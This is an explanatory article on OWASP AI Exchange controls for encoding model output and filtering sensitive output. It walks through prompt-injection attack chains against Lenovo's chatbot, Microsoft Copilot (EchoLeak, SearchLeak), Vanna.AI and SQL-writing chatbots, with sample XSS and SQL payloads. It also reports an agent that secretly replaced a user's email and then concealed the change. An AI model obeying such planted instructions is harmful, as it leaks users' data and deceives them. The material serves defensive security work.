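# Encoding Model Output and Handling Sensitive Output: Two Controls in the OWASP AI Exchange

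## The OWASP AI Exchange and its two controls on model output

The OWASP AI Exchange is a free online guide to AI security and privacy. It catalogues threats to AI systems and the measures, or controls, that builders and operators can take against them. OWASP is the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance for software developers and security staff. Two of the Exchange's controls apply to model output. #ENCODE MODEL OUTPUT keeps the program that receives the output from executing any of it as code. #SENSITIVE OUTPUT HANDLING keeps confidential data in the output from reaching people who have no right to see it.

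OWASP's publications have no legal force. But according to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline, and OWASP's wording appears in procurement questionnaires and audit findings. So it matters how much a control specifies, and the two controls differ considerably in this.

### The project and its authors

Rob van der Veer started the project in 2022 as the "AI security and privacy guide". He is Chief AI Officer at Software Improvement Group and lead author of ISO/IEC 5338, an international standard on the life cycle of AI systems. In 2023 the guide was renamed the AI Exchange, a name meant to stress worldwide collaboration. In March 2025 OWASP made it a Flagship project, a status OWASP gives to work it considers critically important.

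According to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, the Exchange runs to more than 300 pages and has over 170 authors, including researchers, practitioners, vendors and data scientists. Authors go through screening, but anyone may propose a change. Contributors edit the text continuously in a public repository instead of releasing editions. They have waived copyright, so a company or standards committee can copy passages without asking or giving credit.

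Standards committees use the AI Exchange. Through a formal liaison, the group has contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, on AI security, and another 70 to prEN 18282, a draft European security standard written to support the EU AI Act. It also contributes to ISO/IEC 27091, on AI privacy. Van der Veer, whom EU member states elected co-editor in the European standards body, works on all three. The page counts are OWASP's own, and the contributed pages may not all appear in the published standards. OWASP notes that no ISO/IEC standard covers #SENSITIVE OUTPUT HANDLING yet.

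### Where the two controls sit

The Exchange starts from threats and sorts them by how the attacker gets in. Input threats occur through ordinary use of the system, when an attacker gives the model input and observes its output. Development-time threats occur while engineers are collecting data and training the model. Runtime conventional security threats are attacks familiar from other software, such as breaking into a database, that have special consequences when the target is a running AI system.

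The OWASP AI Exchange gives each threat a description, a statement of the harm and a list of controls. Each control has a name in capitals with a # in front. A fully developed entry covers the same points in the same order: what the control is, what it is for, when it applies, how to implement it, how far it reduces the risk, what about it is specific to AI, and where it fails. The last section, "Limitations", is often the most useful to someone deciding whether one control is enough.

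#ENCODE MODEL OUTPUT means rewriting the characters that have a special meaning at the destination, the component that receives the output and interprets it, so that the destination treats them as plain data. The control belongs to the runtime conventional threat "Output contains conventional injection". In OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats*, the authors describe this as the standard encoding problem with one peculiarity, which is that the dangerous text comes from an AI. A model writes a passage that contains an attack, and the attack takes effect when some other component shows the passage on a website or runs it as a command. The authors also count web addresses that carry stolen data out of the system, while granting that on classic definitions this is not injection at all.

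#SENSITIVE OUTPUT HANDLING means detecting exposure-restricted data in a model's output and then blocking it, masking it, stopping the output or logging the event. "Exposure-restricted" is the Exchange's term for data that only some people may see, such as personal details, passwords and access tokens. This control belongs to the input threat "Disclosure of sensitive data in model output". The data can come from the material on which developers trained the model. It can also come from the model's input, which includes augmentation data: the retrieved documents, system instructions and other material that an application adds to a prompt.

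Disclosure counts as an input threat because an attacker only needs to be able to query the model. Sometimes the model reveals data in normal use, without an attacker. According to OWASP, this is because the access rights that protected the data no longer apply once a generative model has been trained on it. For example, if only three people in a company could open a payroll file, a model trained on that file has no way to limit its contents to those three people.

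The two controls address different dangers, so an application that faces both needs both controls. If a customer-service chatbot replies with another customer's phone number, encoding leaves the number readable because it is plain text. If the chatbot replies with a working script that contains no personal data, a filter that looks for phone numbers and passwords will not block it, and the script will run in the user's browser unless the application encodes it.

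### Why model output counts as untrusted

Anyone who can influence the prompt, or a document that the model reads, can influence the model's answer. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* compares this to giving users indirect access to additional functionality. Developers may be tempted to handle the answer like any other internal data because it arrives from inside the application, often over a connection they set up themselves.

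Prompt injection is the usual way to exert that influence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes it as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. Prompt injection is "indirect" when the instructions are in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail. The user may never notice them, because they don't have to be visible on the screen.

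Prompt injection becomes much more serious when combined with older attacks. In cross-site scripting (XSS), text shown on a web page runs as a script in the reader's browser. In SQL injection, text meant as data changes a command written in SQL, the language programs use to communicate with most databases. Both attacks are far older than language models, and developers have learned to suspect whatever a visitor types into a form. But the harmful text can also come from a language model. For example, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page. Someone else asks an AI tool to summarise the page, the model follows the instruction and writes a script into its summary, and the application displays the summary unchanged. The script then runs in that person's browser, even though they typed nothing suspicious and the attacker never visited the application.

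Prompt injection is hard to stop at the model itself. Jason Soroko, a senior fellow at the security company Sectigo, told ReversingLabs, a software security firm, that the flaw is architectural. Instructions and data reach a language model through one channel, and it has no equivalent of a parameterised query, a database command whose structure the developer fixes before the values are supplied, so that a value cannot turn into a command. The Exchange does recommend marking untrusted passages in a prompt and instructing the model to ignore any orders inside them, but OWASP classes this as a partial mitigation because most current models have no strict mechanism for ignoring a region of text. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, now regards prompt injection as unavoidable. Wilson told ReversingLabs that it had at first seemed comparable to SQL injection,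 something that enough care would largely prevent.

The best argument for putting a control after the model is that many of the systems receiving its output can separate instructions from data, which the model cannot do. Output encoding works, as Respan points out, because a browser can distinguish markup from text. A developer can therefore control how the browser interprets the output without being able to guarantee what the model writes. Parameterised queries work for a similar reason, because a database can distinguish a command from a value.

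A browser does not distinguish confidential text from public text, so #SENSITIVE OUTPUT HANDLING has to rely on recognising sensitive data, which is error-prone. OWASP nevertheless wants the check outside the model. Developers can use the system prompt to forbid a model to reveal certain things, but a user can get round this by prompt injection, and the model may also produce sensitive data through misuse or hallucination.

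### The matching entries in the LLM Top 10

OWASP runs a second flagship project on AI, the GenAI Security Project, which publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications. This is a ranked list of risks in software built on large language models. The LLM Top 10 is meant for quick awareness, and OWASP describes it as intentionally incomplete, whereas the Exchange covers every kind of AI and aims to be comprehensive.

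The threat behind each control has a corresponding entry there. For #ENCODE MODEL OUTPUT, it is Improper Output Handling, which covers passing model output to another component without enough validation, sanitisation or encoding. For #SENSITIVE OUTPUT HANDLING, it is Sensitive Information Disclosure. The Exchange links to both entries.

The numbers of these entries change with each edition, which can mislead readers. In 2023, LLM02 referred to what is now called Improper Output Handling, but since the 2025 edition it has referred to Sensitive Information Disclosure. An old audit report that marks "LLM02" as resolved may therefore concern scripts in a browser rather than leaked personal data.

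| Edition of the LLM Top 10 | Improper Output Handling | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2nd (as "Insecure Output Handling") | 6th |
| 2025 | 5th | 2nd |
| 2026 | 10th | 2nd |

In the 2025 text, OWASP warns that an attacker who exploits improper output handling can run scripts in a browser, make a server send requests on the attacker's behalf, gain higher privileges or execute code on the server. The damage grows when the application gives the model more privileges than its users have, or when indirect prompt injection can reach the model. Against all this the entry sets seven mitigations:

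1. Treat the model like any other user, with no trust granted in advance, and validate its responses before they reach the functions that run on the server.
2. Follow OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, a catalogue of testable requirements, for validation and for sanitisation, which removes or rewrites the dangerous parts of a text and keeps the permitted formatting.
3. Encode the output that goes back to users, so that JavaScript or Markdown (a simple notation for formatting text) in it does not lead to code running.
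4. Choose the encoding according to the destination: HTML encoding for a web page, SQL escaping for a database query.
5. Use parameterised queries or prepared statements for every database operation that involves model output.
6. Set a strict Content Security Policy, a group of rules that limits which scripts a browser will run on a page.
7. Log and monitor model output for unusual patterns that may point to an attack.

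The Exchange's entry for #ENCODE MODEL OUTPUT consists of one instruction, to apply output encoding to model output if it is text, and a link to OpenCRE, a catalogue that connects requirements across many security standards. The entry has no section on implementation or limitations.

The fourth item on the list is the most important addition to the short entry, because encoding is always specific to where the output will be used. A semicolon, for example, is harmless in the text of a web page, and HTML encoding leaves it alone. In a shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer, a semicolon can end one command and begin the next. A developer who encoded all model output for HTML and then passed some of it to a shell would have followed the Exchange's sentence exactly and still left the shell open to attack. The fifth item goes further, because a parameterised query removes the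 need for encoding.

The entry is short partly by design. Van der Veer's group concentrates on what AI changes and leaves conventional security measures, such as output encoding, to the many existing works on them. Some of the missing advice also appears elsewhere in the Exchange. Its control on monitoring covers the seventh item. OWASP also recommends checking the arguments that a model passes to its tools and rejecting shell metacharacters, such as the semicolon, but this advice is under #DOS INPUT VALIDATION, a control aimed mainly at attacks that overload a system. A reader who looked only under #ENCODE MODEL OUTPUT would miss it. For practical work, the 2025 text of Improper Output Handling is a better specification than #ENCODE MODEL OUTPUT.

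The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, has adopted the fuller version, citing OWASP in its advice on insecure output handling. It recommends validating output against the expected format, encoding it according to where it will go, and never piping it automatically into a shell. It also recommends using parameterised queries and giving the model the least possible privilege, to limit the damage if output handling fails.

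### From second place to tenth

Improper Output Handling, the risk that #ENCODE MODEL OUTPUT addresses, ranked second in OWASP's 2023 list, fifth in the 2025 edition and last in the 2026 edition, released on August 3 (OWASP, 2026). No other entry fell as far that year. The way OWASP's volunteers made the ranking gives several reasons to doubt that the risk itself has been shrinking.

In earlier editions, practitioners voted on which risks mattered most. For 2026 the project added incident data. Its members collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and built classifiers to sort them. Of these, 6,639, or about 86 per cent, had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter. ReversingLabs reports that the project's leaders did not want a single noisy year of data to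 overrule the collective judgement of practitioners. They thought a quarter was enough to move an entry by a tier where opinion and evidence differed widely.

A rank on this list combines how much practitioners worry about a risk with how often it appears in public records, and neither measures danger directly. Two other entries show how far the two can differ. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten by incident count alone, but the vote kept it in first place. OWASP's explanation, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, is that teams fight prompt injection hard, so fewer clean exploits end up in a public database and the count understates the risk. Misinformation, the entry for false or unsupported output that people or programs act on, was near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record, and it finished seventh.

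Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that output handling had dropped because the entries above it became more urgent, not because it had become safe: "It is a relative move on a crowded list." Other entries did rise. Excessive Agency, which concerns models with too many tools or permissions, climbed from sixth place to third as companies moved from simple chatbots to agents that act on their own. Unbounded Consumption, which concerns runaway computing costs, rose from tenth to sixth.

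Counting is also difficult because a single attack can be both a prompt injection and a failure of output handling, as when it begins with a hidden instruction in a document and ends with a script in a browser. How often output handling appears in the record depends partly on which label a classifier gives such an attack.

Sensitive Information Disclosure raises fewer of these doubts. It kept second place, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a company that makes security scanners, identifies it as the only entry on which the vote and incident data fully agree. According to Respan's summary of the 2026 edition, the entry covers data that escapes through the model's final answer, the arguments the model passes to its tools, its written reasoning, the application's logs, and even the timing and length of its responses. #SENSITIVE OUTPUT HANDLING scans the text of the output,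 so it covers only some of these channels.

Improper Output Handling moved down the list, but its scope widened. According to Respan, it now includes insecure code that AI assistants write for programmers, because OWASP preferred to widen existing entries rather than add many narrow ones. Invicti reports two more additions. One covers terminals and code editors that interpret ANSI escape sequences, which are invisible control codes that can move the cursor or change what appears on the screen. The other covers programs that automatically fetch images and other outside resources named in a model's answer, which can send data to an attacker without the user clicking anything.

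## Model output shown in a web page: injected scripts and data leaked through links

Besides general XSS, OWASP names two special forms of the threat "Output contains conventional injection" that steal data. In the first, an attacker manipulates the model into writing JavaScript that runs and sends sensitive data to a third party. In the second, which needs no script, the model puts the data in a web address, and the data is sent out when the user clicks the link or the browser requests the address as an image.

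The one instruction in #ENCODE MODEL OUTPUT is sound advice against injected scripts, but it does very little to stop data leaking through links and images unless the application does without them altogether.

### Encoding a test script

To find out whether a page is open to XSS, testers often use a harmless script that opens an alert box, a small message window. Suppose that a model's answer consists of this line:

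```
<script>alert("Hello")</script>
```

If a model's answer contains a script that opens a box with the word "Hello", and a server puts that answer into a page between `<div>` and `</div>`, the browser can run the script. It treats a `<` followed by a letter as the start of a tag, so it reads `<script>` as the start of a script element. It then runs everything up to `</script>` as JavaScript, and the box appears. An attacker who can open a box this way can usually run other scripts too, with the same access to the page as the site's own code.

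HTML encoding replaces five characters, as OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* sets out:

| Character | What the browser does with it | Encoded form | What the browser does with the encoded form |
|---|---|---|---|
| `<` | Starts a tag | `&lt;` | Displays < |
| `>` | Ends a tag | `&gt;` | Displays > |
| `"` | Opens or closes a value inside a tag | `&quot;` | Displays " |
| `'` | Opens or closes a value inside a tag | `&#x27;` | Displays ' |
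| `&` | Starts a code such as `&lt;` | `&amp;` | Displays & |

After encoding, the server sends this instead:

```
&lt;script&gt;alert(&quot;Hello&quot;)&lt;/script&gt;
```

The browser finds no tag in the encoded text, so it displays the model's original line, including the brackets, and no alert box opens. The encoder has to replace ampersands first, because replacing them last would turn `&lt;` into `&amp;lt;`, and the reader would see `&lt;` instead of a bracket.

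### Why one encoding is not enough

Browsers read HTML, JavaScript and web addresses by different rules, so the characters that can turn data into a command depend on where in the page the developer puts the model's output.

| Where the output goes | What can break out of the data | A double quotation mark becomes |
|---|---|---|
| HTML text, between two tags | An angle bracket that opens a tag | `&quot;` |
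| An HTML attribute, such as `title="…"` | A quotation mark that closes the value | `&quot;` |
| A JavaScript string, such as `const message = "…";` | A quotation mark, a backslash, a line break or a closing script tag | `\x22` |
| A value inside a URL, such as `?search=…` | An ampersand or a hash sign | `%22` |

In an HTML attribute, a quotation mark in the model's output closes the value, and the text after it can add a new attribute that runs a script. This attack needs no angle brackets, so an encoder that handles only those doesn't stop it, though it would be enough for the text of a page. The developer also has to put quotation marks around the value, because a space ends an unquoted value.

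HTML encoding also fails inside a script, because browsers do not decode HTML codes there and `&quot;` would appear in the message as six characters. HTML encoding does not change backslashes either, and in JavaScript a backslash just before the closing quotation mark makes that mark part of the string. OWASP recommends an encoder built for both the string and the HTML around it, because a browser ends a script at the first closing script tag, even inside a string.

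In a URL, an ampersand starts the next parameter, so the developer writes an ampersand within a value as `%26`. If the finished address then goes into a link, it needs attribute encoding as well. But encoding protects only a value placed inside an address that the developer wrote. If the model supplies the whole address, it can begin with `javascript:`, which makes the browser run the rest as a script when someone clicks the link. Encoding doesn't prevent this, because no character in that prefix needs encoding. The developer has to accept only addresses that begin with http or https.

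Most web frameworks encode text automatically, and gaps tend to appear where a developer switches this off, for example with React's `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`. If an answer needs no formatting, it is simpler for the page's script to assign it to an element's `textContent` property, because the browser then displays it without looking for tags.

### Lenovo's support chatbot

In August 2025 researchers at the news site Cybernews reported an XSS flaw in Lena, the customer-service chatbot on Lenovo's website, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. One prompt of about 400 characters was enough to exploit it. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) traces the attack from the prompt to the browser of a Lenovo employee:

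1. The attacker, posing as a customer, asks about a laptop and adds instructions to give the answer as HTML with an image in it. The image does not exist, and its tag includes a command for the browser to run when loading fails.
2. Lena follows the instructions and writes the tag into its answer.
3. Lenovo's server saves the answer in the conversation history.
4. The attacker asks for a human. A support agent opens the conversation, and the agent's browser treats the saved answer as HTML.
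5. The image fails to load, the command runs, and the browser sends the agent's session cookies to the attacker's server.

Output encoding would have stopped the attack at step 4. If the support page had encoded the saved answer, the agent would have seen the script as a line of strange code at the end of a laptop description. The customer's chat window should also have encoded the answer, because the script ran there too, although in this attack it could steal only the attacker's own cookies.

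A website uses a session cookie to recognise someone who has already logged in. With the agent's cookie, an attacker could have entered the support platform without a password and possibly read other customers' chats. Cybernews also suggests that an attacker might have run system commands and installed backdoors. The researchers did not attempt this, and a script in a web page cannot normally do either, so the suggestion is best treated as speculation.

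Lenovo acknowledged the flaw and had protected its systems by the time of publication, as Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) also reports. The company told Cybernews that it had "implemented corrective actions" without describing them, so it isn't clear whether they included encoding. Cybernews advises companies to sanitise chatbot content before they store it. OWASP prefers to encode as close as possible to the point of display. That seems the better rule for Lena's answers, because a saved answer may later appear in a web page, an e-mail or a script, and nobody can know when saving it which encoding it will need.

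In July 2026, a bank used encoding to fix a flaw in its AI assistant. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how the assistant, at the researchers' own business bank, displayed HTML from its answers as part of the page. The researchers got a script into those answers through a PDF invoice with white text on a white background, and then through the reference lines of two one-cent transfers, though for the transfers they also typed some of the instructions into the chat themselves. A customer who asked for a list of the month's transactions could have set off the script and lost control of the banking session.

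Payment references may not contain angle brackets, so the researchers wrote them in a substitute notation, which the model converted back. A filter on incoming payments would have found no forbidden character, because the dangerous text did not exist until the model wrote it. This is a strong argument for encoding the output instead of relying on clean input. The bank reported a fix two and a half hours after it acknowledged the report, and in a quick retest the assistant's answers seemed always to be HTML-encoded.

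### Keeping the formatting

Encoding everything prevents the browser from rendering the model's formatting. If a model writes `<b>` to make a word bold, the reader sees the tag instead of bold type. To display headings, lists and links, chat products usually convert the model's Markdown into HTML that the browser interprets.

For such cases OWASP recommends sanitisation with DOMPurify, a library that removes dangerous HTML and returns the rest. Encoding is safer wherever plain text will do, because it makes a few fixed replacements, while a sanitiser has to check whether each element and attribute is safe. People regularly find ways round sanitisers, so developers have to keep their sanitisers updated. Developers can also undo the protection by changing the text after sanitising it, or by passing it to another library that changes it.

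### EchoLeak

Removing every script from the output does not prevent the Exchange's other special form, in which data is leaked inside a web address. The best-known example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's e-mail and files. Researchers at Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June.

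Microsoft describes the flaw in one sentence, as "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reproduces this description in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on customers.

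For the mechanism one has to go to Aim Security's account, which Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analyse step by step. They worked from published material and did not reproduce the attack. The chain runs as follows:

1. The attacker sends an employee an e-mail with instructions for Copilot, worded as an ordinary request to the recipient. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection lets it through.
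2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the e-mail together with internal material, follows the instructions and writes sensitive details into a web address in its answer.
3. Microsoft's filter for outside links misses the address. It recognised the usual Markdown notation, in which the address follows the link text directly, but overlooked "reference-style" notation, which puts the address on a separate line.
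4. The answer presents the address as an image, so the browser requests it as soon as the answer appears.
5. Copilot's Content Security Policy (CSP) blocks images from unknown sites. But it permits a Microsoft Teams preview service that fetches any address passed to it. The browser contacts Teams, and Teams contacts the attacker's server with the stolen details in the address.

Security writers call the attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to click on anything, though they must still ask Copilot something that brings up the e-mail.

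HTML-encoding the whole answer and displaying it as plain text would have prevented the leak, but Copilot would have lost its links and images. An application that renders images permits well-formed image addresses, which contain no stray quotation mark or script for an encoder to neutralise. When the browser requests the image, it sends the address and any stolen text in it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that the website receives the full URL and commonly logs it. Percent-encoding would even help the attacker, since it ensures that spaces and punctuation in the stolen text arrive intact.

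EchoLeak's official label is slightly misleading. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, Microsoft filed EchoLeak under a weakness class for failing to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses. That class describes Lenovo's flaw well, but the more important failure in EchoLeak was that Copilot's answer could make the browser send a request to a destination the attacker chose.

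*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier, simpler version of this attack, which used a Copilot flaw from February 2024. A phishing e-mail made the assistant collect data from the inbox and hide it, as invisible characters, in a link that the victim still had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

### Closing the channel

**Sanitising against an allowlist.** The developer lists the elements that an answer may contain, such as bold type, lists and code, and removes everything else. Doing this after converting Markdown to HTML is safest, because both notations for an image have then become the same HTML element and a filter cannot miss one of them, as Microsoft's did. The allowlist also has to exclude outside images, because a sanitiser set up only to stop scripts will normally keep them.

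A safeguard can also act too late, as a second Copilot flaw showed. *SearchLeak* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes a link to Microsoft's own site that carried instructions in its search text. When a victim clicked it, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and put the title of an e-mail, which might contain a login code, into an image address. Microsoft's safeguard wrapped Copilot's output in a code block so that the browser would show any HTML as text, but only once the answer was complete. Copilot displays its answers while it is still writing them, so the browser had already requested the image by then.

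The safeguard was good but applied too late, so Varonis recommends sanitising at the moment of display. In its advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw critical but scored it only 6.5 out of 10. Microsoft recorded no exploitation and had already fixed the service.

A **Content Security Policy** (CSP) can restrict the sites from which a page loads scripts and images, and the browser enforces this whatever the model writes. OWASP recommends it only as an additional layer because developers easily make mistakes when setting it up. The usual weakness is a permitted site through which an attacker can send data out. In EchoLeak this was the Teams preview service, and in SearchLeak, a year later, it was Bing's image search. Both services fetch any address given to them.

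Scripts can get in the same way. ChatGPT can run HTML from a conversation as a live preview, so it can't encode that HTML, and OpenAI relies on a sandbox to separate the preview from the user's account. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) reports that researchers got round the sandbox through a flaw in a mathematics library and loaded their code from YouTube, which ChatGPT's CSP allowed. OpenAI fixed this in October 2026. A month earlier, it had closed a different hole in the preview feature, described in The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

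A CSP also has no effect on requests that don't pass through the user's browser. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers ShadowLeak, an attack in which ChatGPT's Deep Research agent read a malicious e-mail and visited the attacker's web address from OpenAI's servers.

Reddy and Gujral nevertheless credit a strict CSP with closing the gap that EchoLeak used. They ran no experiments, so their table of defences rests on reasoning. Their claim holds only if a "strict" CSP's list of allowed sources excludes every service that fetches addresses on request. Varonis advises companies to review their lists for such services.

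**Restricted domains for links and images.** An application can use a similar list to remove every address outside it before the answer reaches the browser. Unlike a CSP for images, this also covers links the user might click. It has the same weakness with relays, and it makes an assistant much less useful for searching the web, because most good links lead to sites that aren't on the list.

OpenAI therefore checks the whole address instead of the domain. According to AiNews' *How OpenAI Prevents URL-Based Data Exfiltration in ChatGPT AI Agents*, ChatGPT automatically loads only addresses that an independent index has already recorded on the public web, and it warns the user about others. An address containing someone's private data is unlikely to be in such an index. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the company may show the user what the request would transmit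 and ask for confirmation, or block the request.

An attacker could still extract small amounts of data by publishing one page for each letter of the alphabet and having the agent visit them in an order that spells out a secret. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security research blog, suggests refusing repeated visits to the same address, which would slow this attack but not stop it. It also warns that the safeguard works only in products whose developers know about it and adopt it.

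The application can **block automatic fetching** of outside images, so that an attack like EchoLeak requires the user to click. For an assistant that answers questions about internal documents, this is probably the most worthwhile of the four measures, since such an assistant rarely needs images from outside websites. Data can still leak if a user clicks a link, as in the 2024 Copilot flaw. After a similar leak in its Amazon Q assistant for businesses, Amazon stopped rendering links altogether.

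Even then, the developer controls only the application's own interface. People also use AI agents through messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram, which fetch linked pages to show a preview. The security company PromptArmor found that such a preview can send the data out as soon as the agent's message arrives, before anyone clicks the link.

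## Model output run as a database query or a program

Output encoding stops text from acting as a command. This works on a web page, where a script can appear as plain text and the reader loses nothing, but it can't help the many applications that need to run what the model writes. For example, an analytics assistant turns a manager's question into an SQL query and runs it on the company's database, and a charting tool runs a Python program that a model wrote.

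### A value in a query, or the whole query

Suppose a shop's support assistant looks up orders. In the first design, the developer writes the query and the model only picks the customer's name out of the conversation. If the application pastes that name into the query, a crafted name can change the command. With the name `x' OR '1'='1`, the application builds this:

```
SELECT order_id, total FROM orders WHERE customer = 'x' OR '1'='1'
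```

The quotation mark after the x closes the name. Because '1' always equals '1', the database returns every customer's orders. With a parameterised query, the application sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the name separately:

```
Command: SELECT order_id, total FROM orders WHERE customer = $1
Value:   x' OR '1'='1
```

The name can no longer change the structure of the command, so the database looks for a customer with that odd name and finds none. A search for a real customer called O'Brien also returns the right result, without any encoding.

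A placeholder in a parameterised query can hold only a value, so if the model also chooses a column or a sort order, the application has to check that choice against a fixed list. Parameterising the query also doesn't restrict whose data it can return. If the model supplies another customer's name, the database returns that customer's orders, so the application should take the customer's identity from the login, not the model.

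In the second design, the model writes the whole query. A manager asks which customers in Leeds spent the most, and the model answers:

```
SELECT customer, SUM(total) FROM orders
WHERE city = 'Leeds' GROUP BY customer ORDER BY SUM(total) DESC
```

The manager could have asked anything, so the developer can't fix the query's structure in advance and has nowhere to put a placeholder. SQL escaping would double the quotation marks around Leeds, and the database would reject the query as a syntax error. The command `DELETE FROM orders` contains no quotation marks, so escaping would leave it unchanged and the database would run it.

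The advice in the 2025 LLM Top 10 to use parameterised queries fits only the first design. The same entry includes a scenario with the second design, in which a user asks a chat feature to delete all the tables and the application runs the model's query without checking it. If a few dozen prepared queries would cover what users need, the first design is much safer.

### Attacks on chatbots that write SQL

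*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of attacks on the second design. The researchers built a job-advertisement site with a chatbot that used GPT-3.5 and LangChain, a library for connecting language models to databases and other tools. The chatbot's database account had full rights, so the model was the only safeguard. LangChain offered two kinds of chatbot, a "chain" that runs one query per question and an "agent" that can run several. The researchers ran each attack 30 times.

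With LangChain's default prompt, the chatbot carried out every request to delete a table, change a user's phone number or list the table of users. The researchers then added rules to the prompt. One rule allowed only SELECT queries, which read data. A plain request to ignore this rule failed, but a message containing a fake record that the table had already been deleted succeeded every time. Another rule limited users to their own records, and an attacker bypassed it by claiming to be user 2.

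Two further attacks were indirect, with instructions hidden in a job advertisement. One made the chatbot tell other users that there were no jobs, and it worked every time on the chain and 60 per cent of the time on the agent. The other needed several queries, so it worked only on the agent. When someone asked about job descriptions, the agent replaced another user's e-mail address with the attacker's, then answered the question without mentioning the change.

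The researchers repeated the attacks on six more models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Among the models that could run both kinds of chatbot reliably, only the e-mail attack ever failed. GPT-4 resisted it, while PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but then gave the attack away or repeated the update endlessly. These models are obsolete, and their results are now history. The tests of defences, which the researchers ran on an online bookshop, have aged better:

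| Defence | How it works | Attacks it stopped | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database permissions | The chatbot's account can only read | Deleting tables, changing records, replacing the e-mail address | Negligible |
| Query rewriting | A parser narrows each protected table to the current user's rows | Reading other users' data | About 2 milliseconds |
| Preloaded data | The application puts the user's own data in the prompt, so the model need not query for it | Reading other users' data | Under 1 millisecond |
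| A second model as guard | It checks query results for hidden instructions | Both attacks through job advertisements | About 0.4 seconds |

No single defence stopped all seven attacks, but the four together did. The researchers call the guard only a partial mitigation, because an attacker can also try prompt injection on it. But it was the only defence against the false answer about jobs, because the query behind that answer was a harmless SELECT.

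The problem persists with newer models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, planted SQL in table cells and column comments, where an assistant would read it during ordinary analysis. They tried 25 such attacks on the open-source system DB-GPT, changing only the model. The attacks succeeded 48 per cent of the time with GPT-5.2, 44 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 24 per cent with both Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Any unauthorised effect counted as a success, not only destroying data. In tests of two commercial services in May 2026, the rate was 24 per cent on Google's BigQuery and zero on Databricks, whose assistant often cited a policy when it refused. Twenty-five attempts are too few to make much of small differences, but they show that a developer can't rely on the model to refuse.

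### Vanna.AI's charting code

Vanna.AI is a Python library that lets people question a database in ordinary language. Researchers at JFrog, a software security company, examined it in 2024 because they expected to find SQL injection. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) describes a worse flaw in the feature that draws charts, which works as follows:

1. A user asks a question. The model turns it into an SQL query, and Vanna runs the query.
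2. Vanna sends the model the question, the query and a description of the result, and asks for Python code that draws a chart.
3. Vanna passes the reply to `exec`, a Python function that runs text as a program.

The design relied on the model returning only charting code when asked for it. The researchers asked for a SELECT query whose only output was an instruction to put a certain line of Python at the start of every answer. Because the query was valid SQL, Vanna ran it and then included its text in the prompt for the chart. The model followed the instruction, and `exec` ran the added line, which listed the files in the current directory. An attacker could have run any other Python code in the same way.

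A check that allowed only harmless SQL would have passed this query, which changed nothing and read no table. The text became dangerous only when it later reached the Python interpreter. Many applications send model output to both a database and a Python interpreter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a typical SQL agent that writes queries and Python code and reruns them until the results are good enough.

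INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024) classes the flaw as code injection and scores it 8.1 out of 10. Charting was on by default, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-5565 Detail*, so a developer who only wanted SQL could have been exposed without knowing it. JFrog advised developers not to rely on instructions in the prompt. It recommended tools that detect prompt injection, output integrity checks, and running code in a closed environment, or sandbox. Vanna's maintainer responded with a guide to hardening the library.

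Of these measures, only the sandbox works without anyone recognising the attack. For ordinary charts, a simpler remedy is to have the model choose a chart type and some columns from a list, and have the developer's code draw the chart. As in the first design, nothing the model writes runs as a program.

PandasAI, a data-analysis tool, had the same flaw as Vanna. It ran model-written Python directly on its host computer, according to slides from the Black Hat security conference, *From Prompts to Pwns* (2025). *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a variant with Jinja2, a program that fills in page templates. The application used the model's answer as the template itself, so Jinja2 evaluated an expression in the answer and ran a system command. The developer could instead have written a fixed template and passed the answer to it as a value.

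### Limiting what a command can do

When the output has to run, the developer can still restrict what it is able to do.

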